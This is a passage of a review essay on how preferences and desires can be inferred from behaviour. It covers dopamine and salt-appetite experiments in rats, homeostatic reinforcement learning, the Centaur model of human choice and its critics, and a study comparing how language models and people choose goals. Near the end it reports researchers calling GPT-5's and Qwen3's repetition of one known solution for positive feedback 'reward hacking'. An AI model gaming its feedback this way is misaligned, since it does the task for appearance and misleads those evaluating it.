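Observers can also make assumptions about how rational people are overall. The most common is the Boltzmann formula, which goes wrong when errors are systematic. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid the formula by using several imperfect people. For each person, somebody states in advance how far their behaviour can fall short of the best possible. This rules out every reward function under which they would fall further short, and each extra person may rule out more. With enough variety, the method can recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody in the group chooses well. However, it can never rule out a reward function that gives everything the same number, because all behaviour is equally good under it. Somebody also has to state how badly each person chooses, which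 is much of what the observer wanted to find out. And the method assumes that everyone shares one set of wants, which is reasonable for people doing the same job but may be false for a group of dieters.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, estimating preferences and decision errors together and reporting the range of combinations that fit instead of choosing one. The subjects were language models playing repeated games, not people. The method also assumes that preferences and errors are independent, whereas a dieter's errors may well be worst when her cravings are strongest. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single answer, but the range depends on which kinds of error the researchers allowed for.

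Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative" because they include judgements about what it is reasonable for a person to do. They point out that people agree fairly often about one another's wants and weaknesses, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn by observation alone. A machine might borrow these assumptions by asking the dieter, or her friends, whether the cake is a lapse. But her answers are also behaviour, so the machine would have to assume that she is fairly reliable about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even trivial details, such as the order of the questions, change what people say about their own values.

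Facts about the brain might supply some of the missing assumptions. Armstrong argues in his post that even knowing how a person's brain is wired doesn't settle what she wants. His argument depends on the lack of an agreed way to tell which parts of the wiring are wants and which are errors. If one brain system made the dieter seek cake and a separate one made her enjoy it or plan around it, an observer could tell those apart, and would need a smaller assumption about which to call her desire.

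## Brain and animal experiments on drive and wanting

Experiments on rats suggest that seeking a thing and enjoying it depend on separate brain systems. Neuroscientists can work with animals whose history they largely control, recording from single brain cells, removing or stimulating them, and changing the state of the body. They also have mathematical models of what some of these cells compute, so they can check a model against the mechanism as well as the behaviour. Much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release to signal to other cells.

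### The reward prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine cells with a learning rule used in machine learning. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the cells' firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

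The learning rule assumes that the animal keeps an estimate, V, of the reward still to come. At each moment it compares this estimate with what it actually gets plus what it expects next. The difference is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the current reward, V is the reward the animal expected from this moment on, V′ is the reward it expects from the next moment on, and γ is the discount factor. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and γ is 1 for simplicity, the formula gives the following results.

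| Event | r | V′ | V | δ | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Drop |

The animal learns by adding a fraction of each error to its estimate. If the fraction is a tenth, the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.1 after one drop of juice, to 0.19 after two, and to about 0.88 after twenty. This also explains why a rat that already knows a light means food learns nothing about a sound that researchers later add to the light. The rat already expects the food, so the error is zero.

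The formula closely matched the recordings, and Schroeder drew on findings of this kind for his theory of desire. But the cells responded in much the same way to juice and to a morsel of apple, so the signal reflects how much better than expected a reward is, not what the reward is. The model also needed a separate adjustable number for each instant after the light, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks such intervals.

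Later work tied the signal more closely to what an individual animal wants at a given moment. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* (2024), Hill, Hickman and colleagues trained monkeys over several years to bid for juice in an auction where the best strategy was to bid what the juice was worth to them. The monkeys bid different amounts for the same quantity of juice on different trials, and their dopamine responses rose and fell with the bids.

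### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine does not produce pleasure and isn't needed for learning about it. They distinguished "liking", the pleasure an animal gets from a thing, from "wanting", the pull that the thing, or a sign of it, exerts on the animal's attention and movement. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull, which they call incentive salience, need not involve a conscious wish.

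Researchers measure liking in rats by running a solution into the mouth through a tube and filming the face. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar, and gape and shake their heads after something nasty. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the reward circuits of some rats. Rats with this damage stop eating and starve unless someone feeds them by tube, but these rats still showed the normal signs of liking sugar. They seemed to have stopped wanting food even though they still liked it.

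*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which rats learned that an early cue led to a late cue, and the late cue to sugar. Prediction error should be largest at the early cue, the first sign that sugar is coming, and pleasure should be largest at the sugar itself. Wanting should peak at the late cue, when the sugar is about to arrive, and the rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish most often then. The researchers gave some rats repeated heavy doses of amphetamine, waited a month, and recorded from cells in the ventral pallidum, a region through which the reward circuits send their output. Both the earlier doses and a dose on the day of recording increased the cells' response to the late cue, but not to the early cue or the sugar.

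Zhang and colleagues think this is how addicts come to crave drugs that they no longer enjoy and have decided to give up. A dieter who keeps fetching cake she doesn't enjoy might be a mild case. If so, recordings from these circuits could distinguish her urge to get the cake from her enjoyment of it, but someone would still have to decide which to call her desire.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

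How strongly a cue attracts an animal also depends on the state of the animal's body. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt (this is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who wrote the 1998 review). They put 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever, with its own sound, always came out before a squirt of salt solution into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall came out before sugar solution, and another was followed by nothing. The solutions arrived whether or not the rats pressed the levers.

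After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. These rats had never been short of sodium, because laboratory rats eat plenty of salt. The next day the levers came out again, but the rats received no sugar or salt solution.

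The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. The rats treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more interested in levers. Over 80 per cent also made the tongue and paw movements that indicate liking at the salt lever, although the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them.

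Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats the salt solution again, and the rats showed signs of liking it 40 times as often as on any earlier day. That night they drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution in their cages, compared with less than 3 normally. Several days later, when their sodium had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again, even though they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

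In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that brain cells make after they have been active. When rats short of sodium saw the salt lever, the largest rise in Fos, about 1,700 per cent, was in part of the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of dopamine cells. Sodium shortage without the lever produced smaller rises in fewer regions. These comparisons used only 21 rats in four groups, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

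In some other salt experiments, by contrast, rats that had learned an action that produced salt did not perform it more when they first lacked sodium. They did so only after tasting salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because their own rats had a distinctive object to be drawn to. If they are right, a bodily need can immediately change how strongly a cue attracts a rat, while the rat's deliberate choices still depend on how good the outcome was last time.

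The experiment is a clean test of whether a system models a desire, because the rats' bodies changed in a way that the data did not contain. A system trained on all of these rats' earlier encounters with the salt lever would have predicted that the rats would back away from it.

### Putting the body into the model

A model that stores only learned values makes the same wrong prediction. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −1.3 after training. Only new experience could change that value, so the rat should still avoid the lever when it appears on the test day. The rats got no salt during this test. At most, the missing salt would be a pleasant surprise, with δ = 0 − (−1.3) = +1.3. Many such surprises could raise the value to 0, the same as that of the lever that predicted nothing, but they could not make the salt lever attractive. Schultz and colleagues had noted that animals value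 things differently in different internal states, but their formula takes the reward r as given.

Zhang and colleagues repair the model with a factor κ (kappa) that represents the state of the body at the moment the animal meets the cue. There are two versions:

wanting = κr + γV′

wanting = r + log κ + γV′

When κ is 1, the body is as it was during learning, and both versions give the stored value. If lack of sodium raises κ to 5 and no later reward follows the salt, multiplying gives 5 × −1.3 = −6.5, which would make the rats avoid the lever even more. The additive version gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, which makes the lever attractive. Zhang and colleagues use the multiplicative version for ordinary rises and falls in appetite and the additive one for reversals like this. They considered flipping the sign instead, but this would turn the most disgusting of three salt solutions into the most delicious,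 and in real reversals the order of preference often stays the same.

Each need has its own κ, which explains why rats' attraction to the sugar lever did not change. Zhang and colleagues developed the model four years before the lever experiment, partly from an earlier study in which cells in the ventral pallidum fired vigorously at a tone that signaled salt the first time rats lacked sodium. The model therefore got the direction of the change right in a new experiment. But it has no rule for how much κ rises when a rat loses a given amount of sodium, so researchers have to choose a value that fits the data.

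Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and sodium close to their ideal levels, or set points. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the distance of the body from these set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

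Each h is the present level of one quantity, h* is its set point, and n and m control how quickly drive grows with distance from the set point. The reward from eating or drinking is the resulting reduction in drive, D before minus D after. When n = 4, m = 2 and only one quantity is away from its set point, drive is the square of the distance. For example, a rat's set point for sodium might be 10, and a squirt of salt solution might add 3.

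| State of the rat | Sodium before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 |
| Short of sodium | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | +27 |

The same squirt is a punishment in one state and a reward in the other, without anyone having to set a factor for this. Under the formula, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the dieter is 4 units short of energy, a slice of cake that supplies 3 has a reward of 16 − 1 = 15. If she is also 5 units short of water, the reward falls to √(4⁴ + 5⁴) − √(1⁴ + 5⁴), or about 4.7, which fits the common experience that a very thirsty person cares less about cake.

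This explains the rats' behaviour at the first sight of the lever only if they had stored what the lever leads to (a salty taste) rather than how good it was, and worked out its value from their current bodily state. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version that does this, and a simpler one that learns a separate value for each combination of situation and bodily state. The simpler version fails here because the rats had never seen the lever while short of sodium.

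Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same goal, provided that the animal discounts the future:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

If drive falls from 16 to 4 to 0 and γ is 0.9, the rewards are 12 and 4, and their discounted total is 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. The right-hand side gives the same result, 16 − 0.1 × 4 = 15.6. So the plan that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. Without discounting, the total would depend only on where the body started and ended, because the gains and losses in between would cancel, as they did with the potentials in inverse reinforcement learning.

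One experiment on thirsty animals was hard to explain with the older theory that animals simply act to reduce their drives. The animals readily learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same water straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that the brain estimates from taste how much a food or drink will reduce the drive. To explain overeating, they add a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. For a dieter who has just had a heavy dinner, the slice of cake has a reward of −9, but a bonus of 12 would raise the total to 3, so she would still go to the fridge. As with κ, someone has to choose the size of the bonus.

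The two models make different predictions in some cases. In one experiment, rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a cue on eight successive days, and their temperature fell less each time. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that κ cannot explain this, since the body needs no correction when the cue appears, whereas their model rewards a response that prevents a later problem. They also predict that a portion large enough to overshoot the set point will put an animal off, whereas models that multiply reward by need predict that a larger portion is always more rewarding.

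Recordings from dopamine cells fit the idea that need changes reward. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt made these cells fire more slowly than usual in normal rats, but after sodium loss it produced larger peaks than researchers had seen for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reproduces this sort of interaction by adding a drive function to a standard learning model. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the same principle to more elaborate artificial agents, which learn from both their surroundings and the changing state of a simulated body. Whether such an agent would have a drive depends on the theories of desire discussed earlier.

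### What dopamine signals

Researchers now dispute the standard account of dopamine, on which much of this modelling rests. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. One group waited about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings on average before they began to lick at the tone, and the second needed only 8.8, so both took about the same total time to learn. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Learning scaled with the time between trials in the same way when the tone predicted a shock.

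The standard model doesn't predict this. It lets researchers choose what fraction of each error the animal learns from, so they could make it ten times larger for the mice with long waits, but the theory doesn't require this. Burke and colleagues prefer a model that some of the same researchers helped to develop in 2022, in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for what came before it. In that model, animals learn more from each reward when rewards are rare.

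Others have defended prediction errors with new experiments. In work by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, unannounced extra rewards weakened animals' response to a learned cue more than extra rewards that had their own cue. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on that work, concludes that dopamine tracks errors relative to what the animal believes is happening in the task. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat several cues for the same reward as one, which would protect the learned cue and leave the backward-looking model intact. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced mice's water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. The results support the standard model. Mark Humphries, a neuroscientist at the University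 of Nottingham, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the story had felt finished but is not.

The dispute is mainly about how animals learn what leads to what. Whichever side is right, a model will need something more to explain why a lever that had only come before a disgusting taste became attractive overnight. The case that wanting is a process separate from learning may also be getting stronger. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that bursts of dopamine help to produce an animal's response to a cue, as well as teaching the animal about it.

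### From salt to ambition

Salt appetite is one of the easiest drives to model. Physiologists know which hormones signal a lack of sodium, they can cause that lack overnight with two injections, and a single substance corrects it. Even hunger is harder, because several hormones reflect how much fat and sugar the body has, and people eat cake for pleasure and company as well as energy. In these experiments, researchers also mostly predict whether an animal will approach something, which is very different from predicting which of two cakes a person will choose. Keramati and Gutkin's model does at least explain why knowing when the dieter last ate helps a forecaster, since that indicates how far she is from her set point.

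Keramati and Gutkin apply their theory only to rewards that have a bodily regulatory system behind them, and call extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge. They also point out that parents sometimes sacrifice their own safety for their young, which a theory of bodily stability does not explain. Ambition is even harder to explain, because someone who wins a promotion often starts to want the next one, so any set point for ambition would move once she reached it. Love is usually for a particular person, whereas a rat that wants salt will accept any salt.

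Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest a way to connect the two ends. They divide human values into reward systems that all mammals share, such as play, fear and care; human elaborations of these, such as gift-giving and storytelling; and the results of thousands of years of deliberation and culture. They argue that an AI system that started with this division could learn what people value from fewer examples, but they did not test this. They also worry that much of the psychology and biology the proposal relies on may not replicate, and they have started collecting studies that researchers should repeat first. There is not yet an agreed quantity for care or play that could replace h, so nobody can calculate how much of either a person lacks.

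## Experiments on models that predict human choices and goals

Researchers can make a rat need salt overnight, but they can't inject a person with something that makes them want a promotion. Psychologists who study human choices usually record what many people choose and look for a rule that predicts other choices. Machine learning has let them do this on a far larger scale, first with gambles and then with almost any experiment they can describe in words.

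### Centaur

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 problems involving gambles. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. From the choices alone, it also learned the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each further pound won or lost matters less than the one before. It also showed that the value people give an outcome depends on its context, in ways no theory had formalised, though it had learned only about gambles.

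Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build a single model that would cover every kind of experiment. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, with about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. Each text follows one participant through a whole session, recording the instructions, what she saw, what she chose and what happened next. If the dieter had taken part, her text might record that she was offered cake or an apple on Monday and chose cake, and so on through the month.

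Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. They kept these fixed, added about 0.15 per cent as many new parameters, and trained the new ones to give a higher probability to the choices people had actually made. The model was trained only on predicting those choices, not on predicting the text of the instructions. Training took about five days on one processor.

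The researchers held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment to test Centaur on new people. They also tested it on experiments that were not in its training data. In one, players choose between two magic carpets. Each carpet usually flies to one place but sometimes to another, and the player may find a reward on arrival. This game can reveal whether someone plans. If a carpet makes its rare trip and the player finds a reward, a player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same carpet again, while a planner will take the other one, because it usually goes to the place where the reward was. Centaur had trained on the same game with spaceships and planets. In another game, players choose repeatedly among three options and learn from the results which one gives the best rewards. Centaur had trained on versions with two options and with more than three, but not with exactly three.

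The table converts the published scores into the typical probability that each system gave to a person's actual choice.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Earlier psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the earlier models in all but one experiment. The average margin is small by the usual statistical standards, and part of it may come from how Binz and colleagues ran the comparison. They gave each earlier model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur receives each person's session so far as input and can adjust to that person's habits. In the game with three options, the earlier model did badly partly because Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a game with two options.

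Centaur also did better than Llama on logical reasoning questions, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of its training. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which programmers read code and, for instance, said what it would output. Centaur's predictions were again closer to people's answers than Llama's were.

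Binz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the participants came from rich Western countries, and that the texts largely lack details such as age, personality and income. Centaur has therefore had little data from which to learn how missing a meal affects a person's choices.

### Shortcuts and instructions

A forecaster can often guess a person's next choice from the last few. If the dieter has eaten cake on 28 of the last 30 evenings, a forecaster can reasonably guess cake for tonight without knowing what cake is. Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices in much the same way. Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, cut down the text that Centaur receives in four experiments each. Oh and Gobet report that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions, or with little left besides the earlier choices. Neuroscience News reports that when researchers changed the task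 so that the right response was always option A, Centaur still chose the answers that had been correct in the original questions.

Oh and Gobet tested this suspicion on 14 smaller models, which they had trained on the same 160 experiments. They kept the record of past choices but replaced the details of what participants saw, and of what followed each choice, with placeholders. The models lost about three quarters of the information they had learned and did worse than chance, so they had been using more than past choices. The test may exaggerate the loss, since a model can do badly on text full of placeholders simply because its training included no such text. But Lehmen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On the programming studies, Centaur relied less than Llama on earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task.

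These findings are compatible. Everyone in a given experiment gets much the same instructions, so a model can learn what people do there from the options and results, without learning to follow instructions. But if the dieter said that tonight she was choosing dessert for a diabetic friend, a model that ignored her remark would still predict cake.

On new people in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur. All their models scored similarly there, possibly because they had reached the limit of how predictable people are, as with the dieter who gives her unusual answer one time in ten. On 18 experiments from outside the training collection, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the 14 models beat the best ordinary language model in the study, which had no special training on human choices. Oh and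 Gobet conclude that such models reliably estimate how predictable people are only in the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

### Changing "shame" to "shave"

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow the meaning of moral scenarios by changing the meaning while keeping most of the words. Earlier researchers had found that ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correlated very closely with people's ratings, at 0.95. Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 of these scenarios, sometimes changing a single letter, and compared the ratings of people and language models. In the examples below, a negative number means that the act is wrong and a positive one that it is right.

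| Scenario, before and after | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, or to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour, or an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying oneself things, or before feeding one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers, or notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

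GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly distinguished shaving an old man from humiliating him. Schröder and colleagues report notable discrepancies for Centaur as well. They argue that language models generalize to similar wording, whereas people generalize to similar meanings. They also cite the proof by van Rooij and colleagues that nobody can feasibly learn a human-like system from examples of behaviour, though Guerzhoy's objections weaken that support.

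The last row fits their explanation less well. The model's rating rose more than people's did when the student copied notes instead of answers, so some small changes do affect its ratings. The results may also depend on the model. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 failed to reproduce known personality differences between Americans and South Koreans, but its successor GPT-4 did reproduce them. A more capable model than GPT-4o-mini might well detect the shaving.

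Judging an act is different from wanting something, but changing one word can also sharply change the desire a sentence describes. Saving the last slice of cake "for her sister" means the dieter wants her sister to have it, while saving it "from her sister" means she wants to stop her sister from eating it. A system that treats the two sentences as nearly the same will be wrong about what she wants, however well it predicts what she usually does in the evening.

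### Predicting a choice and making one

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time and is then given the person's actual choice, so its mistakes don't accumulate. A harder test is to have the model play the whole game, with its own choices fed back to it. For the dieter, the model would have to generate a believable month of desserts from the first evening, instead of predicting tonight's dessert from last night's.

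Binz and colleagues ran this test on three games. In the horizon task, people choose between two options with uncertain rewards, and tend to try the less familiar one more often when they have more turns left. Centaur earned about as much as people, an average of 54.1 against their 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. In the game with spaceships, some of its runs looked like habit, some like planning and some like a mixture, as with human players.

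*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less success. One of its tasks was a game in which the better option becomes the worse one partway through. Centaur predicted the next choices of simulated players better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it sometimes never switched after the change. The paper also found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of the number of remaining turns in the horizon task, which the task is designed to measure. Centaur can match people's average earnings and still miss that pattern, so this finding is compatible with Binz and colleagues' favourable result. In a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, a simple model made for the test was better than Centaur at both predicting and imitating people.

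### Prediction and explanation

A model that predicts a person's choices well may not explain why she made them. Lin distinguishes between using language models in psychology as stand-ins for people, for instance to try out a questionnaire, and using them as models of how people think. Accurate imitation helps a lot with the first use, but much of the debate about Centaur concerns the second.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough. They also argue that the model lacks the basic limits of human minds, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment, and that even if it did behave like a person, it would be unclear what psychologists could learn from it. In their tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually manage about seven, according to a press report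 quoted in the blog post *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, also mentions superhuman reaction times.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say that Centaur is on its way to being a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They favour programs such as Soar and ACT-R, which set out step by step how memory, learning and other processes might work. These programs rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. But if Centaur were trained on records of people with such memories, it would probably predict them as well as it predicts real people. Because it would fit almost any regular behaviour, its success does little to explain why human behaviour has the regularities it does.

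Orr and colleagues also calculate that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. This overstates the case, because Binz and colleagues adjusted only the parameters they had added, roughly ten per choice. Orr and colleagues' stronger objection is that people and Centaur had never done the same task. Participants in the original experiments often looked at pictures and pressed keys under time pressure, while Centaur read a text description that nobody had given to people.

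In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a machine produce the same behaviour as a person and concludes that it does so in the same way. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's internal activity matched brain scans better than Llama's, which might seem to be evidence of a shared mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore tested other language models on the two-step game (the one with carpets or spaceships), giving them information about how the game works but no special training on it. These models' predictions came close to Centaur's, in some cases with no statistically significant difference, and some untrained models matched the brain scans well too. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about wants with their proof.

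*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) objects to the claim that Centaur can do many kinds of task. Centaur only reads a story about somebody in an experiment and predicts how it continues. The paper nevertheless accepts that such models may become increasingly accurate at this. The objection is a good reason to deny that Centaur is taking part in the experiments, but a reader can understand the characters in a story very well without being one of them.

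Binz and colleagues published their article before most of these criticisms appeared, so they address only the general worry. They mention the warning that researchers in established fields might attack a unified model like "killer bees". According to Orr and colleagues, an earlier draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published version softened this claim. Binz and colleagues conclude that the next step is to turn the model into a theory.

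Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explanation of people's choices. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed rule was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule predicted less accurately than Centaur. In the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then wrote a new rule that blended the two strategies instead of switching between them. It predicted as well as Centaur and fit on one line. Binz and colleagues seem to have scored the new rule on the same people whose choices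 had suggested it, so it still needs a test on others. But the example shows that a model that predicts choices without explaining them can help researchers find an explanation, by showing how much their current one misses.

The critics sometimes ask for more than a model of desire needs. A system could model the dieter's craving without working the way her brain does, as long as it represented whatever makes the craving come and go. The recall of 256 digits is a more serious problem, because forgetting affects what people choose. The dieter may eat the apple because she has forgotten the ice cream at the back of the freezer, and a model with a perfect memory would wrongly predict that she eats the ice cream.

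### Which goals people choose

In these experiments, researchers usually tell participants what to aim for, such as earning points, so a model that predicts their choices well has learned how people pursue a given goal. It may have learned much less about which goals people would choose for themselves.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player chose which of six potions to make, picked ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some used other potions as ingredients. Players had 12 practice turns on assigned potions, then 144 turns on which they could choose freely. They then took a surprise test on every recipe and on two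 new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. Nobody earned extra money or course credit for learning anything, so players largely decided for themselves what to try to learn.

Each model played a text version of the game 50 times, with a record of everything it had done so far. The table gives the averages.

| | Right recipe while choosing freely | Right recipe in the test | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Chose the same potion as last time |
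|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B (Qwen) | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% |

People varied a lot, but they tended to learn one recipe after another and then cycle through the potions, as if rehearsing. Many searched in an orderly way, trying the first and second ingredients on the screen, then the first and third, then the first and fourth, so that they only had to remember their place in the sequence. They did this 13 times on average, and no model averaged more than four.

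GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy potion that worked and kept making it. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. Both models typically scored 17 per cent in the test, or one recipe in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always favoured the first potion on the list and seldom found its recipe. Centaur switched potions more often than people did and learned little, even though it was the only model trained to behave like participants in experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, but it learned nearly every recipe on nearly every run, while people's scores ranged widely. When Molinaro and colleagues combined their measures of goal choice, every model was further from its most similar human than people typically were from each other.

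Prompting the models to reason step by step made them better at the game, but not more human-like overall. GPT-5 made the right potion 99 per cent of the time and repeated its previous choice 98 per cent of the time. Qwen3 repeated itself less, at 69 per cent. Gemini's repeat rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, well below that of people, and it cycled through the potions about twice as often as people did. Telling the models that they were university students taking part in a study for course credit barely changed GPT-5's behaviour, but it made Gemini cycle through the six potions about ten times per game, compared with two for people.

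Molinaro and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and then with invented words, the models chose much the same goals, although Claude learned far more with the acrobatics. When they shortened the models' record of the game to imitate human forgetting, the models still did not search in the orderly way people did. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played through a website like the one people had used, and it tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients even when these had failed.

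In a second game, players filled nets with one kind of sea animal and could switch to another, but switching meant losing what they had caught so far. People stayed with their first choice longer than they should have. GPT-5 stayed even longer, and Claude switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur switched too readily and filled about 20 nets, compared with about 39 for people. Gemini matched people on all three measures, but the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

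There are other reasons to be cautious about generalizing these results. Molinaro and colleagues set GPT-5 to its lowest level of reasoning in the main experiment, and they accept that newer models might behave differently. Oh and Gobet also cite later work by Binz and colleagues, which found that the training developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant makes it behave less like people in experiments. That might help explain the results of the four chatbots, though not those of Centaur. The prompt also never stated the purpose of the game, and someone who is asked which potion she would like to make may reasonably keep making the one that works. The human players probably got bored or wanted to see what else they could do, and the models had no evident counterpart to either feeling.

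The models mostly chose their own goals, which is a different task from predicting a person's goals. Molinaro and colleagues did not show a model one player's first hundred turns and ask which potion she would choose next. A model that always makes the same potion might still predict that a player will get tired of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against substituting these models for people who choose their own goals, but weaker evidence that they can't model such people.

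The experiment also limited the possible goals to six potions. Outside the laboratory, the dieter has no fixed list, and she may decide to train for a marathon or open a bakery. Molinaro and colleagues mention a study that asked people and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to make up tasks, and its title reports that the results diverged. A system that correctly predicts whether she will choose cake or an apple every evening may never predict that she will open a bakery.

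## Experiments on predicting what a particular person wants

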